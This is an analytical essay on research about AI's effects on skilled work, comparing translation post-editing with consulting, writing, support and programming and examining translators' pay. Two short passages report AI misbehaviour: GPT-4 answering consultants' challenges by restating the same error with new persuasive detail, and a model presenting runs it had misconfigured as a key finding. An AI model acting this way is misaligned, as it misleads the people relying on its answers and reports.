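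An unaided comparison group may soon become impractical for work that people no longer want to do by hand. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026) describes a pilot without one. METR gave every participant eight hours of active working time to speed up a script that trains an AI model, and randomly assigned each of them one of two Claude models, Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. Participants have little reason to refuse because nobody has to work without AI, and they cannot hold back tasks because everyone gets the same one. Merali's translation trial took almost the same approach, using all but one in fourteen of its tasks to compare models with each other. This design can show how much a better model adds, but the total gain over unaided work would still have to be estimated.

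## How far the translation findings carry to other skilled work

A machine draft saves a translator time when checking and repairing it takes less time than translating from scratch. The same is true in any job where software produces work that a person is responsible for. But translators have an advantage few other workers share, because the source text beside the draft contains nearly everything they need to judge it.

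| Job | What the AI supplies | What checking involves | How mistakes show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation | A complete draft | Comparing it with the source, sentence by sentence | A fluent sentence can hide a wrong meaning |
| Business writing | A complete draft | Reading it and confirming any facts | Clumsy wording is obvious, but invented facts are not |
| Customer support | A suggested reply | Reading a few lines during a conversation | The customer may say that the advice did not work |
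| Consulting | A recommendation with reasons | Going back through the data and interviews | A wrong recommendation can read as well as a right one |
| Programming | A change to a program | Reading the code and running tests | Tests reveal some faults, and others appear later |

The worker's own skill matters as well, and it varies within every job.

### Writing, customer support and programming

Business writing is the closest of these jobs to translation. In an experiment by Noy and Zhang (2023), 444 college-educated professionals did writing tasks, some with ChatGPT and some without. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) report in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?* that access to ChatGPT cut the time taken by 0.83 standard deviations and raised quality by 0.45. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average person with ChatGPT was faster than about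 80% of the group without it and wrote better than about 67%.

LLMs improved the quality of translations in Merali's first trial by only about 0.17 standard deviations. One likely reason is that a translation has to match its source, and competent translators already manage that without help. A business memo has no fixed content to match, so better prose raises its grade directly.

Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2025) studied 5,172 customer support agents as a large company introduced an assistant that suggested replies. The agents resolved 15% more issues per hour on average, which is 13% less time per issue. That is about a third of the time saving at Terribile's translation company. Suggested replies probably can't shorten much of a support agent's work, such as waiting for the customer to answer.

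Gains varied widely around the average. Novices and less skilled agents resolved 30–34% more issues per hour, while the most experienced gained little. *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to research on AI at work, reports the researchers' explanation that the software had learned how the best agents handled calls and passed this on to everyone else. The best agents had nothing to learn from it. They resemble the fast Swedish and Turkish translators, whom machine drafts helped very little.

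In programming, the measured effect depends heavily on the task. The Decoder's *Frontier Radar #2* cites an early experiment in which an AI assistant cut the time for one clearly defined coding task by 55.8%. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers, the assistant raised the number of completed tasks by 26% on average, which means about 21% less time per task if working hours stayed the same. METR's developers, who worked on large projects they knew well, took 19% longer with the tools of early 2025. Much stronger tools have since replaced the ones used in all these experiments, but the results suggest that the gain on a small, self-contained task is a poor guide to the gain on a whole job.

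### A consulting task that the AI got wrong

In most translation experiments, a machine draft left quality unchanged or improved it slightly. An experiment with management consultants shows that AI can also make skilled people's work worse. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua and colleagues tested 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group. Each consultant first did one task unaided. The researchers then randomly assigned them to continue without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short set of videos and documents on how to use it.

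About half of the consultants, 385 people, planned the launch of a new shoe in 18 steps, such as proposing ideas, dividing up the market and drafting a press release. The researchers had checked beforehand that GPT-4 could do this kind of work well from simple instructions. Consultants with GPT-4 reached the last step in 25% less time. Graders who did not know which consultants had used AI gave the work done with GPT-4 5.7 to 5.9 out of 10, against 4.4 for the work done without it.

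The other 373 consultants had to advise a chief executive on which of the company's brands had the most potential for growth. The spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but details in interviews with company insiders changed the answer. GPT-4 reached the wrong conclusion if a consultant simply gave it the instructions and the files.

| | Without AI | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4 and training |
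|---|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Average time | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Clarity and persuasiveness (1–10) | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The consultants with GPT-4 produced 22–44% more recommendations per hour than those without it. But all three groups produced about 1.35 correct recommendations per hour, because the time saved roughly offset the lost accuracy. The consultants with GPT-4 also produced two to four times as many wrong recommendations per hour, and nothing in the text marked them as wrong.

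AI assistance even made the wrong recommendations more convincing. Graders scored clarity and persuasiveness without knowing the right answer. Among the 105 wrong recommendations, those written with AI scored roughly 7, while correct recommendations written without AI scored 6.0. A wrong recommendation affected the whole piece of work, whereas a fluent mistranslation usually affects one sentence.

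The result also differs from the 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which people who were better than the AI usually gained from using it. The consultants were clearly better than GPT-4 at this task but did worse when they used it. *Who the Agent Rewards* quotes the lead author's explanation that people would "switch off their brains and follow what AI recommends."

The researchers chose the brand task because GPT-4 failed at it, so the experiment shows that such tasks exist but not how common they are. The model dates from spring 2023, and a current one might well identify the clues in the interviews. The consultants' inability to tell the two kinds of task apart is a more lasting finding. Dell'Acqua and colleagues call the boundary of AI ability the jagged frontier, because tasks that look equally hard to a person can fall on either side of it.

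### Checking without a source text

A translator who suspects an error can reread the source sentence, but a consultant has to go back through the spreadsheet and the interviews, which is much of the original job. The checking time *c* in the earlier formula is then close to the unaided time *T*, so a person who checks properly saves very little time. The consultants with GPT-4 finished 7 to 11 minutes early, probably in part because they skipped reading that the unaided group did.

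Omissions are particularly hard to catch. Surge AI, which supplies data to AI developers, tested AI agents on tax work in *DAYJOB* (2026). In one case, a homeowner who had moved out in August 2024 asked whether to sell in October 2026 or January 2027. The agent correctly answered that both dates would preserve a tax break worth up to $250,000, but it did not mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past about August 2027. A translator can find a missing sentence by comparing the draft with its source, but an adviser can notice a missing deadline only if they already know it matters. Highlights can't help either, because the answer contains no wrong word to mark.

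Checking an AI's answer by questioning it brings a further difficulty. *Who the Agent Rewards* describes a study in which more than 70 consultants questioned GPT-4 about its answer to a business problem. When they pointed out errors or pressed it to reconsider, its replies tended to contain an apology followed by the same position with new supporting detail. The researchers called this "persuasion bombing". Translation editors can avoid this problem because they can change a doubtful sentence without discussing it with the model.

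People can also leave the checking to someone else. The Decoder cites a survey in which 40% of workers had received AI-generated work in the past month that looked plausible but had little substance. They estimated that they spent nearly two hours dealing with each case. Workers' estimates of time are often wrong, but a study that timed only the sender would have missed the time recipients spent.

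### Unfinished drafts from current models

For longer projects, even the strongest models often produce work that needs more than correction. Epoch AI tested this on tasks from its own staff's jobs. In the October round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas, including graphic design, short research reports and research planning. Each model had about as much background information as a new employee would get, its own workspace and Google account, and one attempt at each task without human help.

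The two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to its employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Epoch would have rejected every piece of work or sent it back for revision. The researchers removed one task, making basic charts, from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. Epoch now partly automates this step.

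*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, and none had met the employee standard by November. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's general index of AI ability. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at their first attempts and had trouble picking out the most important findings. They also rated their own work above better work by people, so they are probably poor substitutes for a human reviewer.

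Some of the October mistakes were much easier to catch than others. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's style but still drew a graph crammed with information, where a staff designer drew a simple one. Anyone can see that fault at a glance. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set too low a limit on the length of other models' answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models. A reader would need to know how such experiments work, and ask why so many runs had returned no answer, to see that the finding was false.

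Epoch graded models working alone, so its scores do not measure how much time an employee would save by starting from a model's attempt. That depends largely on how long the repairs take, as it did for the Ukrainian translators in *DivEMT*, who changed nearly every sentence and still saved time. An employee could fix a cluttered graph quickly but would have to rerun the faulty experiment, in which case the draft may save no time.

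Models finish an even smaller share of longer or more varied projects. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, Claude Fable 5 matched or beat a paid professional on 15.8% of freelance projects in areas such as architecture, video and data analysis, up from 2.5% for the best agent when the test first came out. The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* covers a test built from multi-week projects with thousands of scattered emails, transcripts and other files. Fable 5 met every criterion on 3% of those tasks, and no model met half the criteria on 31 of the 91 tasks. Newer models have since replaced Fable 5, so the 15.8% and 3% figures are probably too low for current models.

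### Who gains most

Novices gained most in customer support, and slow translators gained most in Merali's trial. The consultants appear to fit the same pattern. Cruces and colleagues report that consultants who scored in the lower half on the first, unaided task improved by about 43% with AI, compared with 17% for those in the upper half.

But these two figures compare the consultants' scores with AI to their own earlier scores, which exaggerates the difference. Some people scored in the lower half because they had a bad day, and they would improve on the next task even without AI. People who were lucky the first time would tend to do worse on the next. One extra point on the first task went with only about 0.17 extra points on the later ones, so luck and differences between the tasks mattered a great deal. A fairer test would compare lower-half consultants with AI to lower-half consultants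 without it.

Cruces and colleagues avoided the problem by grouping people by education instead of by an earlier score. They recruited 1,174 people in Argentina aged 25 to 45. Each had to answer an email from an imaginary boss by reading several sources, finding the cause of a business problem and proposing a solution. About half, chosen at random, had help from an assistant built on GPT-4.1. The assistant improved the performance of less educated people by 1.242 standard deviations and that of more educated people by 0.834. The gap between the two education groups shrank by three quarters, from 0.548 to 0.139.

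This is the strongest evidence here that AI narrows differences between people, but it comes from a task that took about 20 minutes and needed no specialist knowledge. Almost anyone could judge whether the assistant's answer made sense. People with more education also wrote more structured requests, which may explain part of the remaining gap.

AI may narrow the gap between weaker and stronger workers while they use it without making the weaker ones more capable. Immediately after the task, Cruces and colleagues asked everyone follow-up questions without AI. The less educated participants who had used the assistant did slightly better than those who had not (0.171 standard deviations), so relying on AI had not harmed their understanding. By contrast, in an Anthropic study described by The Decoder, 52 software developers learned a new programming library, and those who used AI heavily finished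 marginally faster but scored 17% worse on a test of what they had learned. Developers who asked it for explanations learned more than those who had it do the work.

In other studies, the stronger participants gained more. Cruces and colleagues cite a field experiment in which Kenyan entrepreneurs received an AI business adviser. The adviser had no significant effect on average revenue or profit, but the better performers gained and the weaker ones lost. Data on more than 160,000 software developers also showed gains mainly among the experienced ones. An entrepreneur has to decide which advice suits the business, whereas a support agent receives a reply that already reflects what the best agents do.

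*Who the Agent Rewards* bases its explanation on this difference, arguing that AI helps novices most when the software supplies the judgement and experts most when the person has to supply it. Its main evidence for the claim about experts is an Anthropic study of about 400,000 sessions with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs programs on a person's instructions. People made about 70% of the decisions on what to do, and the agent made about 80% of the decisions on how to do it. About 15% of sessions in which the person showed little expertise ended in verified success, compared with 28–33% of sessions in which the person showed more. When work ran into trouble, novices gave up about 19% of the time and everyone else 5–7%.

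The guide's figures include no one working without the agent, so they can't support its conclusion that agents widen the gap between novices and experts. If novices would have succeeded 2% of the time unaided and experts 25%, the agent would have narrowed the gap, raising the novices' success rate more than sevenfold and the experts' by about a fifth. If the unaided rates would have been 14% and 18%, the agent would have widened it.

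The study also rated expertise from the sessions themselves, including whether the person corrected the agent or the other way round. People may therefore have been rated as more expert when their sessions went smoothly, whatever they knew beforehand. People also chose their own tasks, which may have differed in difficulty. The study left out agents running without supervision, the use for which expert judgement might matter most. *Who the Agent Rewards* (June 2026) describes rigorous study of such long autonomous runs as almost nonexistent.

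Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, tested another kind of skill, the ability to question an AI well and check its answers. At Texas A&M University, 179 students, most of them engineering undergraduates, spent at least three hours a day for three days studying how LLMs work. Each was randomly assigned to use either only the free version of ChatGPT or any resource except an LLM. On the exam that followed, the ChatGPT group averaged 56% and the other group 48%.

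Students who were better at using AI gained significantly more from ChatGPT. Their grades and earlier knowledge did not significantly affect the gain, and beginners benefited most only if they were good at using AI. Giving beginners a list of topics in a sensible order raised their average from 38% to 45% and seemed to help those worst at using AI the most, though both effects were only weakly significant. An extra hour a day made no difference.

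The main weakness is the measure of skill with AI. Anand and Idan list this skill among the things students rated in themselves before the study, but later write that they inferred it from behaviour and never asked students to assess it. The remaining groups may also have differed in motivation, since 20 students dropped out of the group without ChatGPT and only 9 out of the other. The study also measured learning rather than the production of finished work. At most, the result shows that skill with AI is worth testing directly at work.

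The consulting experiment suggests that a short course is not enough to teach people when to doubt the model. Training in how to use GPT-4 slightly raised the quality of the consultants' work on the shoe launch. On the brand task, trained consultants were right less often than those who had GPT-4 without training (60% against 71%), though this difference was significant only at the 10% level.

Translation research shows that AI can favour weak workers in speed and strong workers in accuracy. Slow translators have more time to save, as in Merali's trial, but editors who know the subject catch more of the machine's mistakes, as Minder and colleagues found. An employer who measures speed on routine work will therefore tend to find that AI helps the weakest workers most, while one who measures errors on difficult work may find that it helps the strongest most.

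### Where comparable measurements are missing

Some translation findings recur in several jobs, but others have no counterpart in the experiments on other work.

| Finding in translation | Other skilled work |
|---|---|
| A machine draft saves time | Recurs in writing, support, consulting and most programming trials, with METR's 2025 trial as the main exception |
| Editing a draft gives about the same quality as unaided work | Quality rose in writing and on the shoe launch but fell on the brand task |
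| Fast workers gain least | Recurs in customer support |
| People misjudge how much time they save | Recurs in METR's programming trial |
| Fewer corrections need not mean less time | No comparable measurement in these experiments |
| Highlights help people catch errors but do not make them faster | No comparable measurement in these experiments |

The last two gaps exist partly because translation is easier to record. Researchers can compare a translator's draft and final text character by character, while a consultant may ask ten questions, copy two paragraphs and rewrite the rest. But the records needed for a similar comparison can exist, because the consultants' software logged every request and every answer from GPT-4.

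Planting errors would carry over to other fields more easily. The brand task worked like one very large planted error, since the researchers knew the right answer and could count how many people reached it. A test in law or medicine could plant several smaller errors in a draft, such as a missing deadline or a wrong dose, and record which ones professionals found with and without highlights. It would show whether the gain of about 16 to 19 percentage points from real highlighting software in translation holds where checking takes longer.

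Most of these studies also lack a comparison with the AI working alone. The writing and support studies compared assisted people with unaided ones, so they can show whether AI improves people's work but not whether people using AI do better than the AI alone. Epoch compared models with its own standard for employees but did not test employees who used the models. Merali's second trial did grade unaided people, assisted people and the AI alone, and the strongest models alone scored higher than the people who used them. Those were short tasks that the models could complete. On work like Epoch's, where every model fell short of the standard, a competent employee should still be able to improve on the model's attempt, but nobody has yet measured how long that takes.

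## Whether faster work raises earnings and output

A translator who works 45% faster earns 45% more per hour only if the pay per word stays the same. Agencies usually pay less per word when they supply a machine draft, so much of the gain can go to them or their clients. In most other jobs, economists have so far found little effect of AI on earnings, and few executives have noticed any effect on their firms' productivity.

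### The rate for editing a machine draft

Suppose a draft saves a share *t* of the working time and the agency cuts the rate per word by a share *d*. The translator's hourly income is then

(1 − *d*)/(1 − *t*)

times its old level. It stays the same if the cut equals the time saved, and it falls if the cut is larger.

In the Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation*, Petr Čermoch, who translates television subtitles into Czech, said one big agency cut its rate from $5.00 to $1.50 per minute of video when it switched to post-editing. To keep the same hourly income, a subtitler would have to work 3.3 times as fast. The largest average speedup for any language at Terribile's company was 2.3 times, from English into French, though most of those texts were marketing material. In the earlier example, where checking takes a third of the unaided time, even a perfect draft could only triple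 a translator's speed. At $1.50, that translator could keep the old hourly income only by checking less carefully.

Another translator, who works on legal, financial and academic texts, told the newspaper that agencies had cut word rates by about 50%. The table shows a translator's hourly income after rate cuts of different sizes, as a percentage of what they earned unaided. The 45% gain corresponds to the 31% time saving in Merali's first trial.

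| Gain in output per hour | Rate cut by 40% | Rate cut by 50% | Rate cut by 70% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45% (Merali's translators) | 87% | 73% | 44% |
| 66% (Terribile's company, average) | 100% | 83% | 50% |
| 130% (Terribile's company, English to French) | 138% | 115% | 69% |

The 40% column matches what Belgian agencies pay. *Lost in compensation* (Girletti and Lefer, 2025) surveyed 370 freelance translators in Belgium and Switzerland. Belgian agencies paid an average of €0.06 per source word for post-editing and €0.10 for translation, about 40% less. Post-editing also took about 40% less time per word at Terribile's company, so translators who worked at those speeds for Belgian rates would earn about the same per hour either way. The middle half of unaided jobs would bring in €33 to €82 an hour, and the middle half of post-editing jobs €32 to €86. These figures ignore the discounts that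 agencies often take for sentences that resemble stored translations. They also combine two different groups of translators, so the close match may be partly luck. But agencies know roughly how fast post-editors work and have a reason to set their rates accordingly.

A translator's hourly income can stay level while the income from each text falls. If a 1,000-word job that used to pay €100 now pays €60, the translator can earn the old total only by using the time saved to translate 67% more words.

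Speed gains also vary far more than rates. In their report on the Belgian answers, *Survey on rates, pricing methods, and income satisfaction* (2025), Girletti and Lefer list average agency rates of €0.05 or €0.06 per word for post-editing in all four of the most common language pairs, against €0.09 or €0.10 for translation. At Terribile's company, changes in speed ranged from a 130% gain for French to a 7% loss for Swedish. A flat discount of this size would leave the French translators better off and cut the Swedish translators' hourly income by 44%.

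Under pay per word, translators also earn less per hour when a draft is bad, because the rate is the same whether the sentences need one correction or a complete rewrite. Of the 81 Belgian freelancers who gave a preference, 59 thought an hourly rate suited post-editing best. Agencies used a rate per source word in 63 of the 79 cases respondents described, and an hourly rate in nine. The agencies' hourly rates averaged about €33 for post-editing and €35 for translation, but these averages come from only seven and five people, respectively. Translators paid by the hour don't lose income on bad drafts, but they earn nothing extra for working faster with good ones.

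Translators who generate the machine draft themselves can keep the gain from working faster. If they charge the full translation rate, a 45% gain in output raises their hourly earnings by 45%. About 39% of the Belgian respondents said they had at least occasionally used machine translation, charged the full rate and not told the client. The true share may be higher, since some who answered "never" added that they consult machine translation for certain sentences but don't regard this as post-editing.

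### How common the cuts are

Two 2024 surveys cited by Girletti and Lefer give conflicting results on whether translators' rates are falling. In the European Language Industry Survey, which had 919 freelance respondents in 49 countries, most freelancers reported lower prices for the first time in the survey's history. In the other, about 70% of 600 respondents, most of them freelancers, said their rates had risen or held steady.

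Both results could be right. Belgian agencies paid around €0.10 per word for translation in 2018 and still did in 2024, before adjusting for inflation. A freelancer who charges the same rates for each service as before, but now does half the work as post-editing, earns an average of €0.08 per word, 20% less than before. That person could truthfully say in a survey that their rates had not changed.

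Work has moved towards post-editing elsewhere too. Bowker and Rodrigues (2026), in *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI*, surveyed members of Quebec's translators' association in late 2025. More agreed than disagreed that their work was shifting from translation to post-editing, and many had lost work to AI. Of the 197 who answered a question about leaving the profession because of AI, 29.4% were considering it. Only 175 of roughly 2,750 members completed the whole survey, and worried translators may have been more likely to respond.

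Pay may affect quality by changing who accepts the work. Many experienced translators told the Financial Times that they refuse post-editing, and that people with less skill are taking their place. Mark Rawson, a translator in Taiwan, called thorough checking "two or three times harder than pure translation work". If experts leave, the remaining editors may miss more of the machine's mistakes, as translators without specialist knowledge did in Minder and colleagues' experiment. Editors who must hurry to maintain their income may also do worse than those in the quality experiments, most of whom worked at their own pace.

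### Fewer jobs for human translators

The evidence suggests that clients buy less human translation even as rates fall. Lower rates could in theory bring in enough extra work to keep translators' total income the same, but if the rate fell by 40%, clients would have to buy 67% more words.

*AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, a working paper from the business school INSEAD, examined a large online labour market after Google introduced neural translation in 2016–2017. It compared the change in languages that Google's new system covered with the change in languages it did not, a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose jobs in the covered languages fell from 1,000 to 800 a month, while jobs in other languages fell by 10%. Without the new system, jobs in the covered languages would probably have fallen to about 900, so the researchers would attribute the other 100 lost jobs to the system.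 This reasoning holds only if both groups would otherwise have followed the same trend.

*AI-Driven Labor Substitution* reports fewer transactions both across the market and for individual translators. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet) ?*, which appears to describe an earlier version of the study, calls the drop "considerable". Work fell more for analytical texts than for those with cultural or emotional content. According to *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025), the translators' earnings fell without a significant change in prices, so they lost income because they had fewer jobs. The Belgian post-editors, by contrast, earn less for each word.

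Transaction counts are a limited measure of demand. A client who stopped hiring on the platform may have used Google's raw output, or may have gone to an agency that paid someone to edit it. The study can't distinguish between these cases, and in the second, some of the work would have moved off the platform rather than disappeared.

New translation projects on major online marketplaces also fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch, according to the Financial Times. This figure has no comparison group, so part of the fall may reflect weaker demand for online freelancers in general. Llanos-Paredes and Frey compared 695 local labour markets in the United States and found lower translator employment where people used Google Translate more. The Financial Times reports that translators' share of all US employment, excluding freelancers, is now almost 20% below its peak.

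Total output may still have grown, because companies can now translate material they would never have paid a person to translate. But they can also publish much of it unedited. The newspaper reports that more companies are dropping the editing stage as they become satisfied with raw machine translation.

### Earnings and hours in Denmark

Most skilled workers are salaried, so finishing tasks faster doesn't change their pay until their employer raises it or they move to a better-paid job. Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, tested whether AI chatbots had begun to raise pay in Denmark. They linked large surveys of chatbot use to official records of earnings and hours, then compared changes over time using difference-in-differences.

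Most employers in the occupations most exposed to AI had started chatbot initiatives, and workers reported that the tools made them more productive. Yet two years after ChatGPT's launch, the effects on earnings and recorded hours were close to zero for both individual workers and whole workplaces, and the estimates ruled out effects larger than 2%.

An effect on earnings below 2% is consistent with the large gains in experiments. If a worker uses a chatbot for tasks that take up 10% of the week, and it cuts the time for those tasks by 30%, the worker saves 3% of the week. If the employer passed on a third of that saving as higher pay, earnings would rise by 1%, which is too small for Humlum and Vestergaard to distinguish from zero.

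Recorded hours are also a poor measure of time saved by salaried staff, because someone who finishes a report early usually starts something else or works more slowly, and their recorded hours don't change. An average across occupations could hide a large loss in a small one such as translation. The results run only to late 2024, before the much stronger models and agents of 2026.

Employers created new tasks, including overseeing AI output and building AI into existing processes. Some people who adopted chatbots moved into higher-paying occupations where the tools were more useful, but too few did so to raise average earnings.

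### What executives report

*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia, and 69% of their firms used AI. In the original February 2026 version, more than 80% of executives had seen no change in productivity over three years, according to *Does AI Really Boost Productivity?* (Hazan, 2026). In the March revision, according to People Matters, 89% had seen no change in productivity and more than 90% had seen no effect on employment.

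These answers are opinions, and workers' own estimates of AI's effect are often wrong. Executives can consult sales and staffing figures, but a gain of 1% or 2% would be hard to distinguish from normal fluctuations. The survey is therefore good evidence against large gains at most firms, but weak evidence against small ones.

The executives expected AI to raise productivity at their firms by an average of 1.4% over the next three years, with output rising by 0.8% and employment falling by 0.7%. On these forecasts, firms would use about half of the gain to produce more and half to employ fewer people. Employees instead expected employment to rise by 0.5%.

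### Four explanations

The simplest explanation is that the gains are still small when spread over a whole job. More than two thirds of the executives used AI regularly, but their average use was 1.5 hours a week, or less than 4% of a 40-hour week. Even if AI doubled their speed during those hours, they would do less than 4% more work. This explanation fits the average firm, though staff may use AI more than executives do. It doesn't fit customer support or translation, where AI can affect most of the working day.

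Another possibility is that people spend the saved time on new tasks. Hazan cites a 2026 study by Workday, a business software company, which found that workers spent 37–40% of the time AI saved them on reviewing and correcting its output. At the upper figure, a reported saving of 30% would be a real saving of about 18%. This can help explain why self-reported gains don't appear in earnings data, but it is no reason to dismiss the time savings measured in translation, because those timings already include most of the checking. The new oversight tasks in Denmark also support this explanation, but the Danish records can't show how much time those tasks take or how much they are worth.

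There is direct evidence from translation for a third explanation, that clients get the gain through lower prices. A firm that judges productivity by sales in money may then miss the gain. If an agency's editors handle 66% more words per hour and it charges 40% less per word, its sales per hour of editing stay about the same. An economist who adjusted for the fall in price would record a large rise in productivity, but the agency's executive could reasonably report none.

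Prices probably fell so quickly in translation because clients can easily compare agencies and can use the machine without a translator. In jobs where clients can't do these things, workers or firms may keep more of the gain. The Danish study found no large change in earnings, but it did not measure the prices customers paid, so it can't show who received any gain.

The last explanation is that productivity gains take time to appear. In what economists call the *productivity J-curve*, firms first spend on training, data and new ways of working. Official statistics count this spending as a cost but leave out most of what it builds, so measured productivity can fall before it rises. Hazan gives the example of the electric dynamo, which arrived in the 1880s but brought measurable productivity gains only in the 1920s, after manufacturers had redesigned their factories around electric motors.

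Baslandze, McClure and colleagues also found a gap between the productivity gains US finance chiefs report and their firms' revenue, probably, they think, because revenue takes time to catch up. But they found that the typical firm had added little capital, because most firms rent AI from its developers. Renting lets firms adopt AI faster than factories could rewire, so the delay may be shorter. But firms may also have put off the slower work of reorganising, in which case most of the delay is still to come.

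Delay is a weaker explanation in the case of translation, because agencies reorganised their work around machine drafts within a few years. Translators' pay per word had already fallen by the time most other employers began to use chatbots.
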